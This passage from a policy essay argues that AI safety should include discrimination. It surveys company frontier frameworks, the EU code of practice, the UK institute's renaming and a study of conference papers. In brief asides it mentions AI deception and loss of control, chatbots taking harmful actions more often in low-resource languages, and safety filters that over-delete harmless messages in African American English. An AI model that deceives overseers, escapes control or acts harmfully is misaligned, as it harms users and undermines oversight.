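A single team has good reason to focus on some harms, because people who can test whether a model helps to make a virus are seldom experts in employment discrimination. But teams can specialise without narrowing the definition of safety, just as surgeons can concentrate on surgery while "medicine" includes many other specialities. Dividing the work is harmless if another team takes the rest and has comparable access, money and power to stop a launch. One has to check each company and government to see whether it has such a team.

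People do disagree about fairness. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that harmful stereotypes can be hard to separate from accurate knowledge of the world, that perceptions of bias vary with culture and setting, and that policymakers have to weigh fairness against accuracy and privacy. Amsterdam had to choose among fairness measures that could not all be satisfied at once.

Injury and discrimination are less different than they look, because people agree about some cases of each and dispute others. They agree that a death is a loss but disagree about how much risk of death is acceptable, which is why speed limits are controversial. They also agree that some unequal treatment is wrong. Hardly anyone, for example, would defend a car that detects adults but misses children. Manipulation is at least as hard to define as discrimination, since advertising, teaching and election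 campaigns all try to change minds, yet Google DeepMind includes "harmful manipulation" in its safety framework. Excluding discrimination because it is vague would mean excluding manipulation too.

When a safety team cannot settle a disagreement, it can still report several measures for each group, record who objects to which measure, and leave the choice to someone with the authority to make it. This is less satisfying than a single pass mark, but it gives a court or council a record to judge.

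Laws against discrimination don't remove the need for engineers to prevent it. Negligent killing and making biological weapons are also illegal, but no one concludes that engineers can stop working on brakes or that AI companies can stop testing for dangerous knowledge of biology. The law mostly acts after harm has occurred and someone has noticed it, and rejected job applicants can seldom tell that they were discriminated against. Discrimination law still helps engineers because it identifies the groups to compare and the reasons that can justify a difference. This partly answers the objection about disagreement.

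Kyle (2025), the British technology secretary at the time, made a milder version of the argument in a letter to a parliamentary committee, saying that other programmes in the same department dealt with bias. These included the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects that reduce bias and discrimination, and work on AI assurance, meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI responsibly. Supporting such projects is useful, but it is not the same as testing the most capable models before release. The division of labour leaves a gap unless somebody with access to those models also tests them for discrimination.

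### Capability thresholds in company policies

The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have published frameworks for managing severe risks. These usually contain if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must add safeguards before releasing it.

Bengio and colleagues compare the frameworks of 12 companies. Nearly all cover at least one of three risks: biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and highly autonomous AI. Several cover more than one. Only NVIDIA and Cohere list discrimination.

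| Company | What its framework covers | How it responds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI that improves itself | At the "critical" level, halts development until safeguards meet a set standard |
| Meta | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks | Does not release a high-risk model; stops developing a critical one |
| NVIDIA | Cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and manipulation, unlawful discrimination at scale | Requires more documentation and more senior approval as the risk score rises from 1 to 5 |
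| Cohere | Malicious use; harm in ordinary use, including illegal discriminatory outcomes | Rates likelihood and severity in context and adapts safeguards to the use |

NVIDIA compiled its general list of hazards from consultations, market data and databases of AI incidents, according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The company considers such a list suitable when it knows a model's capabilities and use. For frontier models, it added a separate risk analysis, which identified discrimination as one of four hazards. A model with the highest risk score needs approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. This requirement is weaker than OpenAI's and Meta's promises to stop, but it does involve people outside the product team in the decision.

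Cohere's approach is closer to ordinary hazard analysis because it judges the likelihood and severity of harms in the settings where customers use the model. Its framework also covers users with no bad intentions, such as a recruiter who asks a model to summarise CVs and may pass over good applicants as a result.

The other ten omit discrimination partly because a new capability usually triggers their commitments, and a model can discriminate without one. The Dutch tax authority's risk model did so even though it could not generate text. A trigger for discrimination would have to measure something else, such as how many people a model affects and how its error rates differ between groups. For instance, a company could promise not to sell a model for screening job interviews while it misinterprets speakers of one dialect twice as often as others.

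A company that leaves discrimination out of its framework may still address it elsewhere. Microsoft's framework, for example, sends models with low or medium risk through the company's separate Responsible AI programme. But these companies have not publicly committed to act when discrimination reaches a stated point. Adding discrimination to the frameworks might achieve little by itself. Bengio and colleagues report that frameworks seldom set numerical limits on risk, that no standard outside audit exists, and that companies have kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly.

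### Discrimination in the EU's code for general-purpose models

The people who drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also disagreed about whether a risk has to come from advanced capabilities. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which are separate from the rules for high-risk systems such as hiring programs. The code's safety chapter covers the most advanced general-purpose models.

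The Act's recitals mention harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of general-purpose models. The second draft of the code nevertheless made it optional for companies to consider discrimination, and the third draft, from March 2025, kept it optional. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the digital rights organisation CDT argues that the drafters read the Act too narrowly, as covering only risks caused by high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

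Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* takes the opposing view, shared by the Act's lead negotiators, that a risk can affect a whole society simply because very many people use a model. Suppose a model wrongly rejects one in 100 qualified applicants because of their ethnic background. If one company uses it to screen 500 qualified applicants, five are wrongly rejected. If employers across Europe use it to screen 5 million, 50,000 are wrongly rejected, although the model's capabilities have not changed. Scale is clearly the better test for discrimination, while capability is more informative for biological weapons, where one skilled user could be enough.

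Civil society groups also argued, in a joint letter published by CDT (2025), that the draft departed from the international consensus in the 2025 safety report, which included risks to fundamental rights. The comparison was accurate at the time, but it made the case for including discrimination depend on a report whose scope changed a year later.

The final version of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, was a compromise. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also identify other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds public security and the well-being of society to that list.

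A company therefore has to consider whether its model creates a systemic risk of discrimination, but may conclude that it does not. By contrast, it has to assess the four specified risks whatever it expects to find. As a result, a developer who sees no sign of discrimination may never run the comparison between groups that would reveal it.

IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, as saying that they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. The article also reports that he and other members accused the Commission of allowing late changes that weakened risk assessment and public transparency.

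### A renamed institute and a narrower report

When the UK founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

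Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. In a written statement ten days later (Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*), he said that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had, and that its work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". This is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description, unless the institute had never done much of what Sunak promised. In that case, the renaming mostly dropped a commitment rather than ending existing work.

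The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was "deeply concerned" about the change. Kyle referred to deciding what counts as bias, but the government's institute could do the easier task of measuring how a model treats different groups and publishing the figures, without ruling on which differences are unlawful. Its staff already measure dangerous capabilities without deciding how the law should treat them.

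The international safety reports went through a similar change. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise on them, and Yoshua Bengio chairs both editions. The 2025 edition has a section on bias, which it classes as a risk from malfunctions, along with reliability problems and loss of control. The section covers race, gender, age, disability and dialect, and gives the example of a model for expectant mothers in rural Malawi that fails because its training data came from mothers in urban Canada.

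The heading "Malfunction" suits the Malawian example but not the hospital score, which worked as its makers had specified. The report describes how malfunctions can cause serious harm even when users intend none. Dobbe objects that developers can foresee the harm once they know about a malfunction, and that calling it unintended from the user's point of view can shift blame to people who could not have prevented it.

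The 2026 edition no longer covers bias as a risk in its own right. Bengio and colleagues restricted it to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and acknowledged in a footnote that this excludes bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. One of the core writers, Shalaleh Rismani, had led the interviews with practitioners about FMEA and STPA, so the omission did not come from ignorance of social harms. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope because knowledge about emerging risks is especially uncertain and because the report should complement other work, including that of a United Nations scientific panel on AI. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

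The 2026 edition still covers weak human oversight, warning about automation bias and about decisions made too fast for a person to check. It also covers unequal treatment, but under robustness. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages that were scarce in their training data, many of them from the Global South. This is an example of Varshney's problem of rare cases. The report includes it because it weakens a safeguard, although speakers of those languages also get worse service.

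### What 69,290 papers count as safety

Companies and governments may draw a narrow boundary around safety that researchers ignore. Silva and Oduro looked for this boundary in 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. They then used it to examine the safety and ethics papers in more detail and discard those that treated the subject as a side issue, which left 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

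The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). That year, safety overtook ethics, which had 1,213 papers. About 11 per cent of safety abstracts mentioned harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. The two fields also used different evidence.

| Evidence or method | Safety papers (%) | Ethics papers (%) |
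|---|---|---|
| Automated measurements | 93.8 | 68.5 |
| Data from participants | 1.1 | 9.8 |
| Systems in use | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Audits | 0.4 | 4.9 |

Silva and Oduro's definition of safety accounts for part of this contrast. Drawing on company frameworks and the field's own research agendas, they defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They defined ethics as research on the harms that AI causes to people and groups. They classified papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless the papers treated bias mainly as a frontier safety problem. These choices made it likely that ethics abstracts would mention harm to people far more often than safety abstracts.

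The label for harm was also narrow. It excluded general references to "harmful content" and abstracts that mentioned only catastrophic risk. An abstract about stopping a model from helping to cause a pandemic could therefore be labelled as mentioning no harm to people. The 11 per cent figure measures attention to social harm, and does not show that the other 89 per cent of safety researchers are indifferent to human welfare.

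Adding the two groups of papers together approximates the wide concept that Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer, and changes the picture considerably.

| | Silva and Oduro's definition of safety | Safety and ethics papers together |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all papers in 2020 | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| Share of all papers in 2025 | 6.4% | 12.4% |
| Abstracts that mention harm to people or groups | 11% | 55% |

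Safety's share grew about 13-fold with the narrow definition and about two and a half times with the wide one, where more than half of the abstracts mentioned social harm. Both figures are valid, but anyone quoting one should state which definition it uses.

A definition of safety can widen to cover many more technical subjects while taking in only a little more research on social harm. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, whose definition of safety includes robustness and explainability. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro's method put only 27 per cent in safety, 31 per cent in reliability, 32 per cent in general machine learning and 10 per cent in ethics.

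Silva and Oduro are particularly interested in harm to Black people. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this result is partly due to their sorting rules, and they offer three checks that they consider independent of the labels. One check, the number of safety papers that mention race, is not independent, because the rules had already classified most papers on racial bias in language models as ethics.

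The other two checks are better evidence because reclassifying a paper wouldn't change its wording or where it appeared. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers across both fields that dealt substantially with race. Only three described the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, and 55 per cent of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5 per cent of all the papers. The count leaves out papers in the reliability and general categories, and papers that discuss race but don't mention it in the abstract, so the true number is probably higher.

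The results also count against the idea that excluding social harms from safety keeps researchers focused on catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety conference papers, or 1.3 per cent, were mainly about the control of untrusted models, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three quarters dealt with interpretability, attacks on models or alignment training. Much of that work may help to prevent a catastrophe indirectly, and the study left out workshops, journals and company reports, where some of the research on dangerous capabilities appears.

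Silva and Oduro conclude that the field treats a harm as catastrophe or as bias depending on who suffers it, not how severe it is. They base this on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought takes the prosperous white man to represent all of humanity. Their data show where the boundary lies but not why it lies there. The capability triggers in company frameworks would exclude discrimination against people of any race, and funding or the habits of conference reviewers could also separate the fields. Interviews with funders and reviewers might help distinguish these explanations.

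The most practical finding is that safety measures can themselves discriminate. Several papers in the collection found that filters for abusive language, and training meant to make models harmless, had worse effects on racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. All of them presented this as an ethical problem, but in STPA terms, a filter that deletes a harmless message is a control that acts when it should not. A team that measured only how much abuse the filter blocked would consider it a success. To find the fault, the team would also have to count the harmless messages the filter deletes in each dialect.
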